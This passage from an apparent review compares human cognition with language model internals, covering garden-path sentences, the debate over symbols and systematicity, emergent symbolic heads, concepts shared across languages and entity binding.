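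Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tried to build human-like limits into small transformers. Some of the limits weakened attention to distant words, while others depended on the words in between. One of the latter gives recent words their share of attention first. If "warehouse" takes 60%, then "resident", which would otherwise have received 80%, gets 80% of the remaining 40%, or 32%.

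Across six sets of reading data, models with limits that depended on the words in between fitted best, as interference theory predicts, but no model with limits fitted significantly better than an ordinary transformer. Earlier studies found that limits based on distance improved the fit, but this may not hold for other models and training texts.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

Most people stumble over "The old man the boat" because they take "man" as a noun when it is the verb. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. They disagree about whether readers consider one structure at a time or several in parallel, and whether readers repair a wrong structure or build a new one.

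In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) investigated both questions in language models. One of their sentences began "After the politician signed the bill". A comma can come next if the bill is what the politician signed, and "was" can come next if "the bill" starts a new clause. Pythia-70M preferred the comma.

The researchers found 65 features that strongly influenced this choice. Several in the later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. When the researchers strengthened the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features and moved the end of the clause back to "signed", the model came to prefer "was". Changing random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses grammatical categories, but the circuit is incomplete. On its own, it produced a preference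 about 3.5 times as strong as the full model's. Many of its features only detected single words such as "the", which favour neither reading.

Features for both readings were usually active at the same time, which fits theories that people consider several structures in parallel. This overlap may also explain why garden-path sentences produce only mild surprisal in language models.

People slow down far more at the critical word than a model's surprisal predicts. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, suggest that the delay comes from revising the sentence's structure. They built a program that assigns probabilities to possible structures and measured how much each new word changed them:

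update = D(structures after the word ‖ structures before it)

D measures the difference between two probability distributions. In "The dog chased the table", the last word is unexpected but the structure is not, so surprisal is high and the update is small. In "The old man the boat", the second "the" is a common word but causes a large update.

This measure fitted reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal did. The program also considers several structures at once, so people's long delay on these sentences doesn't prove that they consider only one.

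Models and people differ most clearly in how they answer questions about a sentence after reading it. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often say that the boy fed the chicken, although someone else fed it to him, seemingly because their first reading lingers. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2B questions about two other kinds of garden-path sentence, and it answered 83% correctly for one kind and 71% for the other.

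These answers depended on almost none of the features that had guided the model's reading. The overlap was zero for one kind of sentence and 0.2% for the other, and changing the subject and object features barely affected accuracy. The model did not seem to repair its first structure or build a new one. Many of the most important features just promoted the answer "Yes" and were also active on phrases such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller could not rule out that the model builds a new structure somewhere, but any such structure had little influence on its answers.

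## Variables, rules and the dispute over symbols

The rule that an English verb agrees with its subject applies to any noun, even a new one. "The blicket is red" is correct and "The blicket are red" is wrong, whatever a blicket is. In this rule, "subject" works as a variable, a placeholder that any noun can fill.

The simplest rules with variables are patterns of repetition. In ABA, the third item repeats the first, as in "ga ti ga" or "lamp river lamp". In ABB, it repeats the second, as in "ga ti ti". A person who has learned ABA can complete "paper horse" with "paper" without having seen either word in that pattern before.

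A learned statistical association connects particular items instead. Someone who has heard "The boy loves apples" and "The boy loves oranges" could learn that "boy" always follows "the" and that "apples" follows "loves" half the time. These transitional probabilities don't apply to words the learner has never heard. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about whether human thought depends on variables and other symbols, and whether a neural network could have them.

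### Patterns in made-up speech

In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants can learn such patterns. Each infant heard about two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The researchers then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from behind a flashing light. They expected infants who had learned the pattern to look longer at the light when a sentence broke it. In the first experiment, the infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar.

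Transitional probabilities can't explain this result because every test syllable was new. A second experiment ruled out learned sequences of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. A third compared ABB with AAB, so infants could not succeed just by noticing that a syllable came twice in a row. Across the three experiments, 46 of 48 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. A simple recurrent network, a common model of language learning at the time, could not distinguish the patterns because it learned about each word separately. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn in two ways, by tracking statistics and by manipulating variables.

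The infant result may not be reliable. In *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*, Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to extend the study and then repeat it closely. A later replication led by Geambașu tested 96 infants in four laboratories with the original recordings and found no difference in looking time. This failure to replicate weakens the case that people have variables before they can talk, but it doesn't cast doubt on variables in human thought, because adults can easily learn ABA.

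### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that thought requires symbols comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The paper compares classical theories, in which the mind operates on symbols as a computer does, with connectionist theories, in which the mind is a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another.

They defined a classical system by two properties. Its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and its processes depend on how those parts are arranged. A classical machine can turn any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, whatever P and Q stand for. In the network they described for comparison, one unit stands for "P and Q" and excites another that stands for P. The "P and Q" unit does not contain the P unit, and the link between them does not help the network get from "R and S" to R.

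Their main argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". People do not learn their language as a list of unrelated sentences, as a tourist might memorise a phrase book.
2. The same is true of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
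4. The units of a connectionist network have no parts of this kind, so a network could have one of these thoughts and be incapable of the other.
5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although a network of neurons may carry out its symbolic operations.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the connection between such abilities systematicity. They expected most animals to have it too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

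A network could have one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if the two units have nothing in common, there is no reason why a mind with one should have the other. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. A network that can't explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a system of symbols is not an alternative to the classical theory.

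### Smolensky's reply

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some critics of the argument argued that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and others that specialised networks can be more systematic than the two claimed. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already tried many times to build networks with structured representations.

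The most detailed proposal came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1990. He suggested that a network could combine each item, called a filler, with a role such as "subject" or "object", and add up the results. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, write a version of this as

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here E is the network's representation, each f is a list of numbers for one filler, and each r is a list of numbers for that filler's role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second to produce a grid. W and b convert the sum of these grids into the network's format.

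Suppose "cats" is [1, 2] and "dogs" is [3, 1]. Adding them gives [4, 3] for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" (leaving out the verb). Now let the subject role be [1, 0] and the object role [0, 1]. The first sentence becomes a grid with rows [1, 3] and [2, 1], and the second becomes a grid with rows [3, 1] and [1, 2]. Here each word has its own column. With other role vectors, every number in the grid can mix both words, but a simple calculation still recovers each word as long as the role vectors are independent.

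In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that a word mixed into a grid isn't really part of the grid the way a written word is part of a sentence, so it cannot cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that researchers had offered in answer to the challenge and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

### Three stages in Llama3-70B

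Smolensky's proposal was about how to design a network. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in a model that nobody had designed to have them. They gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen words. A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", "stone cup stone" and "paper horse", in which case the right next word is "paper". The model supplied the right word 95% of the time. An ordinary induction head would not help here, because it copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and "horse" has not appeared before.

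Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the problem in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads match the second "lamp" with the first and copy information about its place in the example instead of its identity, which marks the word as an A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt use the marked words to predict that another A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that fills role A in the unfinished example and promote "paper".

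The patching experiments separated a word from its role. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. The ABA prompt ended in the unfinished example "paper horse" and the ABB prompt in "horse paper", so the right answer to both was "paper". When the researchers copied activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt at certain heads, the model's preference moved towards "horse". The patch must have carried something like "the next word is a B", because copying the answer itself would have favoured "paper".

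To find the retrieval heads, the researchers compared two prompts that followed the same rule, one ending in "paper horse" and the other in "horse paper". The answer had the same role in both prompts, and only the word differed. The table summarises the evidence for each kind of head.

| | Symbol abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a patch changes | The role, at the last word of each example | The role, at the end of the prompt | The word, at the end of the prompt |
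| Where the heads attend | From the last word of an example to its earlier copy | From the end of the prompt to the last word of each example | From the end of the prompt to the word that should come next |
| When their outputs are most alike | When the role is the same | When the role is the same | When the word is the same |

Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

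Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at only 0.13 with scores for ordinary induction heads, so the two seem to be different components. The symbolic heads' scores correlated at 0.82 with those of heads that produce function vectors. A function vector is a pattern that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make a model perform that task in another text.

This is good evidence that the model computes roles and uses them, but the roles may be very simple. In both patterns, A is the first word and B the second, so "A" might mean only "the first word". Adding an extra word at the start of some examples would help to test this, since it would change the positions but not the pattern of repetition. Even a position would be a variable in the sense defined above, because any word can fill it.

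### What kind of training produces roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example and one unfinished one. Most were transformers with the design of the smallest GPT-2. To test whether a network used roles, they recorded its average activity at the third word of ABA examples and of ABB examples. They then swapped one average for the other while the network read a new ABA prompt:

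z ← z − e_A + e_B

Here z is the activity at the third word, and e_A and e_B are the two averages. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer the other rule requires.

| Training data | Flip rate with the least variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% from 500 words |
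| Number of rules | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Words that appear in only one role | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

The first row is the least surprising, because networks with few examples memorised them and failed on new ones. The last row is more informative, because every word appeared only as an A or only as a B. The networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but they could do so by learning which words were As and which were Bs. Li and Webb then swapped the A and B words. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, while those with a much larger vocabulary passed.

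Variety also affected when roles appeared. With 50 or 100 words, transformers learned to answer correctly without roles, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. A far smaller transformer had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it mastered the 50-word task. Li and Webb suggest it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three transformer features that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. A plain multilayer network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to master the task. A second task, in which networks matched attributes to individuals, gave similar results for both variety and design.

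The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not the other two stages. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of their activity, one for each role. For only one of the two rules, later layers then rotated these parts so that the right word ended up where the output layer reads it. The evidence for the rotation comes from probes and the geometry of the activity, not from interventions. Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other identified a word's role perfectly in the first five layers. In the last five, they identified whether the word was the right answer.

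Two transformers that complete the same pattern can therefore share the step that finds the rule and differ in how they apply it. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing stages. Nobody yet knows how the plain network works. Its flip rate shows that it uses something like a role, but it could compute and apply that role in a third way.

### Whether the roles are symbols

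Roles and the words that fill them count as symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense only if they are reusable parts of larger representations and the model's behaviour depends on how they are combined. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested for both properties by fitting Smolensky's formula to the activity of language models. In GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the activity on the variable parts of the prompts with the formula's output at every layer. This reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar.

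The formula also let them edit a single part. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in the role of describing the object and added it in the role of describing the subject. When they asked for the sentence in the present tense, the model answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked 90% of the time on average. This partly answers the objection that blended parts cannot cause anything.

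Another test addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about "John as the lover". The researchers left certain combinations of word and role out of the data they used to fit the formula. For example, "scientist" might appear in the sentences but never as the subject. The formula can predict the missing combinations only if the model builds each one from a separate word and role. In a sentence with three such combinations, guessing which word goes where would succeed one time in six. The formula did much better in seven language models.

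The match with classical symbols is only approximate. In Llama3-70B, the outputs of the first two kinds of head carried some information about the particular words, so the roles were not fully abstract. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the activity at the full stop, and it reconstructed them more accurately from the formula's output than from the models' activity. This suggests that the models have the structure the formula describes, but with errors. The researchers also chose the possible roles in advance, and the formula doesn't show how a model builds its representations.

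Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that systematicity follow from the design of the mind, not just happen to be present. Li and Webb's networks do not meet this requirement, because the same design produced networks with roles and networks without them, depending on the training data.

### What remains of the dispute

Yang and colleagues think their results partly support both sides. Llama3-70B has no built-in machinery for symbols, which counts against the claim that a network needs it for abstract reasoning. But the model seems to have developed such machinery, which supports the claim that abstract reasoning requires symbols of some kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network merely implements a classical system, as they had always allowed, though that reply would be stronger if the implementation were exact.

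Griffiths and colleagues instead argue that the ability to produce new sentences no longer shows that people think in symbols. Researchers used to draw that inference from this and other abilities, but about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 writes have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. Griffiths and colleagues would keep symbolic systems at Marr's computational level, as descriptions of the problems that people and networks solve. They add that these networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems.

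Griffiths and colleagues' argument is strongest if networks have no internal symbols. If networks succeed only because training gives them something close to symbols, the same abilities in people are still evidence that people have something like symbols too. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for more research on mechanisms. The studies of Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS make this possibility more likely, at least for the tasks they cover, but the symbols they found are learned and imprecise.

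### Abstract rules in the human brain

Human reasoning isn't perfectly abstract either. People judge whether an argument is valid less accurately when its content conflicts with what they know about the world, and language models make similar mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain may also process symbols only approximately. But many other mechanisms could produce these mistakes, so the similarity is weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism.

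McCoy and colleagues found that they could describe how models represent a list most accurately with roles that count from both ends, such as "second from the left and third from the right". Earlier research found that people represent the positions of letters in a word's spelling in the same way. The similarity may be partly due to the method, because roles that count from both ends would also fit a network that counts from only one end.

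Brain recordings show where the brain carries some information about rules. In 2001, Jonathan Wallis and colleagues trained monkeys to respond when two pictures matched or when they differed, depending on a cue. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded according to which rule applied, regardless of the particular pictures. In 2008, Judit Gervain and colleagues measured blood oxygen in the brains of newborns who were listening to made-up words. The response was stronger to ABB words than to words with three different syllables, but ABA words produced no such difference. Newborns may therefore detect immediate repetition without having general variables.

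Neuroscientists have also simulated how the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, could use one piece of information to point to another, much as a role points to a word. The simulation shows that brain-like circuits could do this, but it doesn't establish that the brain does.

Researchers could adapt the comparison from the patching experiments for people by recording brain activity at the last word of "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp", where the word is the same and only its role differs. A decoder trained on some words would have to identify the role for new ones. Researchers would also have to rule out the effect of hearing a word twice in a row, which by itself changes the brain's response.

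## Concepts shared between languages

The words "small", "petit" and "小" express the same idea in English, French and Chinese. Someone who speaks all three languages could store that idea once and link the three words to it, or keep a separate version for each language. A language model could also do either.

Researchers can test whether two languages share a concept by transferring a model's activity from one language to the other. For example, they could record the activity for "hot" in an English sentence and insert it in place of the activity for "petit" in a French one. If the model then answers in French as though the sentence were about heat, both languages use that representation.

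A model could also pass this test by translating everything into English, working in English and translating the result back. It would differ from a model that uses shared concepts when English has no exact equivalent for a word. For example, French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person. A model that translated both as "know" would have to recover the distinction from the rest of the sentence.

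### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each answer. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. Other features respond to the language of the text and help select "large", "grand" or "大". The researchers then replaced each part of the calculation in turn.

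| Part | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym" features for "opposite" features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | "Hot" features for "small" features | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Features for one language for those of another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages, so Haiku passes the causal test here. The synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength, though this threshold was similar in each language.

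Of the 27 features classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, so the features with the most influence varied between languages. The graphs also leave out part of the central step, because the "opposite" features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, and attribution graphs cannot show this.

The researchers measured how often paragraphs on many topics activated the same features as their translations. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often active for both versions of a paragraph. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

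English still has a special position in Haiku. The multilingual features for "large" often connect more strongly to the English word than to its translations, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

### Separating a concept from its language

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to study translation in Llama-2-7B. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

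Patching at any of the first 12 layers made no difference, and the model gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching at the next few layers produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and patching later than that produced "libro", the Italian for "book". The output language was therefore set before the concept. Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

These results left open whether the model has one concept of a book or a different one for each language. If there is only one, the activity for a German word might be a simple sum:

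z(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

If a model represents a concept separately from the language, averaging the activity for "book" over several languages would leave the concept unchanged and blend only the language parts. If each language had its own concept, the average should mix different concepts. Dumas and colleagues averaged over prompts with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result in place of the activity for "lemon". The model gave the Chinese for "book" with higher probability than when the activity came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from combining languages. Six other models showed the same improvement.

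This is strong evidence that the models can separate a concept from the language of the prompt. It does not rule out translation through English, because activity that contained the English word "book" would also remain after the averaging. Dumas and colleagues also used simple words and did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

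### Whether models work in English

Much of the evidence for an English step comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to the activity at an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · h)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, W is the output matrix, and p gives the probability of each token if the model had to answer immediately. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used this lens on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and "花" only near the end.

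Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts, and that "flower" appears because the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They did not conclude that the model translates into English first. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they measured how closely the activity lined up with the model's output words. The alignment stayed at about 20% of the level for an actual word until the last ten of 80 layers, then rose to about 30%, so most of the activity in the middle layers pointed in directions that the lens cannot read.

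Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred account. They had four models write whole sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model produced that word. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model built to handle 23 languages. The English equivalent often appeared first for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B it seldom did for words such as "the" and "of".

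They also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Patterns taken from English sentences worked better than patterns from the language the model was writing in, which they consider evidence that the models choose these words in English. But a model trained on far more English than other languages may produce a cleaner pattern for "animal" from English sentences even if all languages share the concept.

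In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that models map languages, code, images and sounds into one shared space. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the lens showed Chinese in the middle layers even when the input was English. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture, showed no clear intermediate language, yet its middle layers still represented translations of a sentence in similar ways. This suggests that languages can share representations without passing through a dominant language.

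Wu and colleagues also intervened in the shared space. Steering the model with the difference between "good" and "bad" in English changed the tone of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using the same contrast in those languages. English number words could also alter sums written in digits. After "4=1+", the researchers used these words to push the model towards a number one smaller than the right answer, and it wrote "2+1" instead of "3". At the best setting, this worked more than 90% of the time.

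Wendler and Wu both describe a shared space that lies nearest to the dominant language. Their accounts, together with the results from BLOOM, explain the evidence better than word-by-word translation into English does. But the strength of the English bias depends on how researchers measure it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activity. The logit lens showed much more English than a probe that compared the activity with typical patterns for each language. In Llama-3.1, the lens could indicate English at layers where the probe already indicated the language of the task. Bayazit and colleagues did no causal tests to settle which method better reflects what the model does.

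### Shared grammar and shared words

Language models can share grammatical concepts between languages, as well as word meanings. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity at one layer into features, to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For the same property, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most important for gender in all 15 of the languages that mark it.

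Removing all the features shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. Some features that mattered to a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features during translation. This often switched a sentence from present to past tense, for example, without affecting other grammatical properties. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough, and strong interventions sometimes produced nonsense.

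Llama, with over 90% English training text, shared grammatical features between languages about as widely as Aya. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which compares models trained on between 90% and 20% English, reports that circuits for determiners and prepositions remain mostly language-specific. This fits the finding that words such as "the" seldom pass through English, perhaps because they often lack an exact equivalent in other languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) concludes that languages are only partly merged inside models, so a change made in one language may carry over to related languages with side effects.

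Some attention heads copy whole concepts from one part of a text to another. An ordinary induction head copies a word such as "waxwing" one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that also made later tokens of the word more likely, which suggests that the heads were copying the word as a unit. These heads, called concept induction heads, attend to the end of a word, where its meaning is usually available.

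In Llama-2-7B, switching off concept heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Switching off token heads had the reverse effect. With 32 token heads off, the model tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

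The researchers tested whether the concept heads carry meaning independently of language by copying the output of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function vector heads, which represent the task, changed the language but not the concept. These results match those from swapping operand and language separately in Haiku.

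Feucht and colleagues compare the two kinds of head with two routes in human reading, one that converts letters into sounds and one that goes directly from a written word to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The patient had apparently lost the first route but kept much of the second. The model's paraphrases resemble these errors, but the resemblance only shows that both systems can handle meaning separately from form, not that they do so in the same way.

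### How bilingual people store words

Psychologists have long debated whether people translate through their first language. In 1994, Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed the revised hierarchical model, in which bilinguals have a separate store of words for each language and one shared store of concepts. Beginners reach the meaning of a foreign word largely through its translation in their first language. Direct links between the new words and the concepts grow stronger with exposure and proficiency, as *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) explains.

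Kroll and Stewart had fluent Dutch-English bilinguals translate lists of words. Grouping the words by category, such as animals or furniture, slowed translation from the first language into the second but not the reverse. They inferred that only translation into the second language relied on meaning. In 2010, Marc Brysbaert and Wouter Duyck argued that the evidence for a separate store of words for each language was weak and that even second-language words seem to activate meaning directly.

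A rival account, BIA+, has one store for the words of both languages. A written word activates similar words in either language, and a later stage chooses a response that suits the task. *A multimodal multiplex of the mental lexicon for multilingual individuals* (2025) describes supporting evidence that people using only one of their languages still recognise cognates, such as "film" in Dutch and English, more easily than other words, and that false friends, such as "room" (Dutch for "cream"), still interfere. In a 1999 experiment by Michael Spivey and Viorica Marian, Russian-English bilinguals who heard an instruction in Russian to move a stamp ("marku") often glanced at a marker pen.

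*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) reports a similar advantage for cognates in language models. The models had particular trouble with identically spelled false friends. This resembles the human pattern, but a model may give both words the same tokens, which would cause confusion whether or not it stored words as people do.

Cross-language priming provides evidence of shared meaning that doesn't depend on similar spelling. In a 1997 study of Hebrew-English bilinguals, Tamar Gollan and colleagues flashed a word too briefly for people to notice, then showed its translation. A word in a person's first language made its translation easier to recognise, even though Hebrew and English use different alphabets. Priming from the second language to the first was much weaker.

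Brain imaging also suggests that a bilingual person's languages share a store of concepts. In 2014, João Correia and colleagues scanned Dutch-English bilinguals as they listened to animal names. A decoder trained on one language could identify the animals in the other, using activity in the left anterior temporal lobe. People with damage to this region on both sides of the brain lose knowledge of objects whether doctors test them with words, pictures or sounds, which is why many neuroscientists consider it a hub for meaning. The semantic hub hypothesis for language models is named after this theory.

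A 2025 study of Chinese-English bilinguals found a common core of meaning in the brain, with an overall shift for each language and smaller changes that affected some groups of meanings more than others. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* compares this finding with an additive description of a translation model, similar to the sum that Dumas and colleagues used. However, brain scans may be too coarse to distinguish a shared representation from separate groups of neurons for Chinese and English.

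### Dominance and proficiency

English in a language model resembles a person's first language in some ways, but it becomes dominant for a different reason. Many bilinguals learn one language years before the other, so the second can build on words they already know. Developers usually mix languages throughout training, and English dominates because the training data contains more of it.

A dominant language also affects models and people differently. In Schut and colleagues' experiments, English patterns steered the topic well when the model was writing in other languages, much as words from a first language prime those from a second. But the English patterns worked even better than patterns from the language the model was writing in, whereas in people, repeating a word usually primes it more than its translation does. This comparison is only suggestive, because steering a topic and recognising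 a word are different tasks.

A bilingual's two languages become more equal with greater proficiency. In 2010, Jon Andoni Duñabeitia and colleagues found equally strong priming in both directions between Basque and Spanish among people who had learned both from early childhood. Brinkmann and colleagues note that proficiency and the age of learning also affect how much the brain regions used for grammar overlap between two languages.

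For models, most of the evidence comes from comparing different models or languages rather than tracking one model as it improves. In Schut and colleagues' study, the more multilingual models relied less on English words. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that a Qwen-based reasoning model's internal activity was closer to its activity in English for languages with plenty of training text than for rarer languages. These seemingly conflicting results are compatible if better knowledge of a language connects it more closely to shared concepts and makes English words less important. The revised hierarchical model predicts a similar change in people.

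*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tests this idea more directly by improving a model's knowledge of a rare language without giving it more translated examples. It reports preliminary evidence that translation also improves, which is expected if learning a language strengthens the links between its words and the concepts the model already has.

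## Linking properties to things and beliefs to people

Binding means linking each property or possession to the right person or object. "Mia has the key and Tom has the coin" mentions the same people and objects as "Mia has the coin and Tom has the key." A reader who remembered only the people and objects could not say who has the coin, because that depends on which person goes with which object.

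Roles such as "subject" don't solve this problem, since Mia and Tom are both subjects. The model can't have learned the answer in training either, because this Mia and this coin weren't in its training data, so it has to bind them as it reads.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model gives the two members of each pair matching tags, called binding identifiers. They mostly studied LLaMA-30b, using short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. In their account, the activity at each name and country is roughly a sum:

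activity at name k = name + b(k)

activity at country k = country + c(k)

Here k is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches his.

When the researchers replaced the activity at "France" with the activity at the first country in another text, the model placed Alice in the new country and kept Bob in his original one. They also altered the model's position signals so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. This made almost no difference, so the model does not pair names with countries by word position alone.

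In the most direct test, the researchers swapped the tags. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to one item and subtracted it from the other. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

| Tags swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
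| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, so the original answers return. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

Tags from one task also worked in another. With three pairs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, tags from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Larger models used the tags more reliably, and Li and Webb found that small networks developed them only when the training data was varied enough. But for one question-answering task, Feng and Steinhardt describe a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

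### Finding the right pair in a long list

Later research found that such tags are not enough for longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) described three ways a model could find the right item and designed a patching test to tell them apart. One text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. Another reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They copied the activity at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer.

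| What the copied activity contains | Answer it produces in the first text |
|---|---|
| A position ("the second pair") | Jam |
| The content of the question ("Ann") | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer ("pie") | Pie |

Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used a mixture of all three mechanisms. Position worked well for the first and last pairs or groups in a list of 20. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, because the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups.

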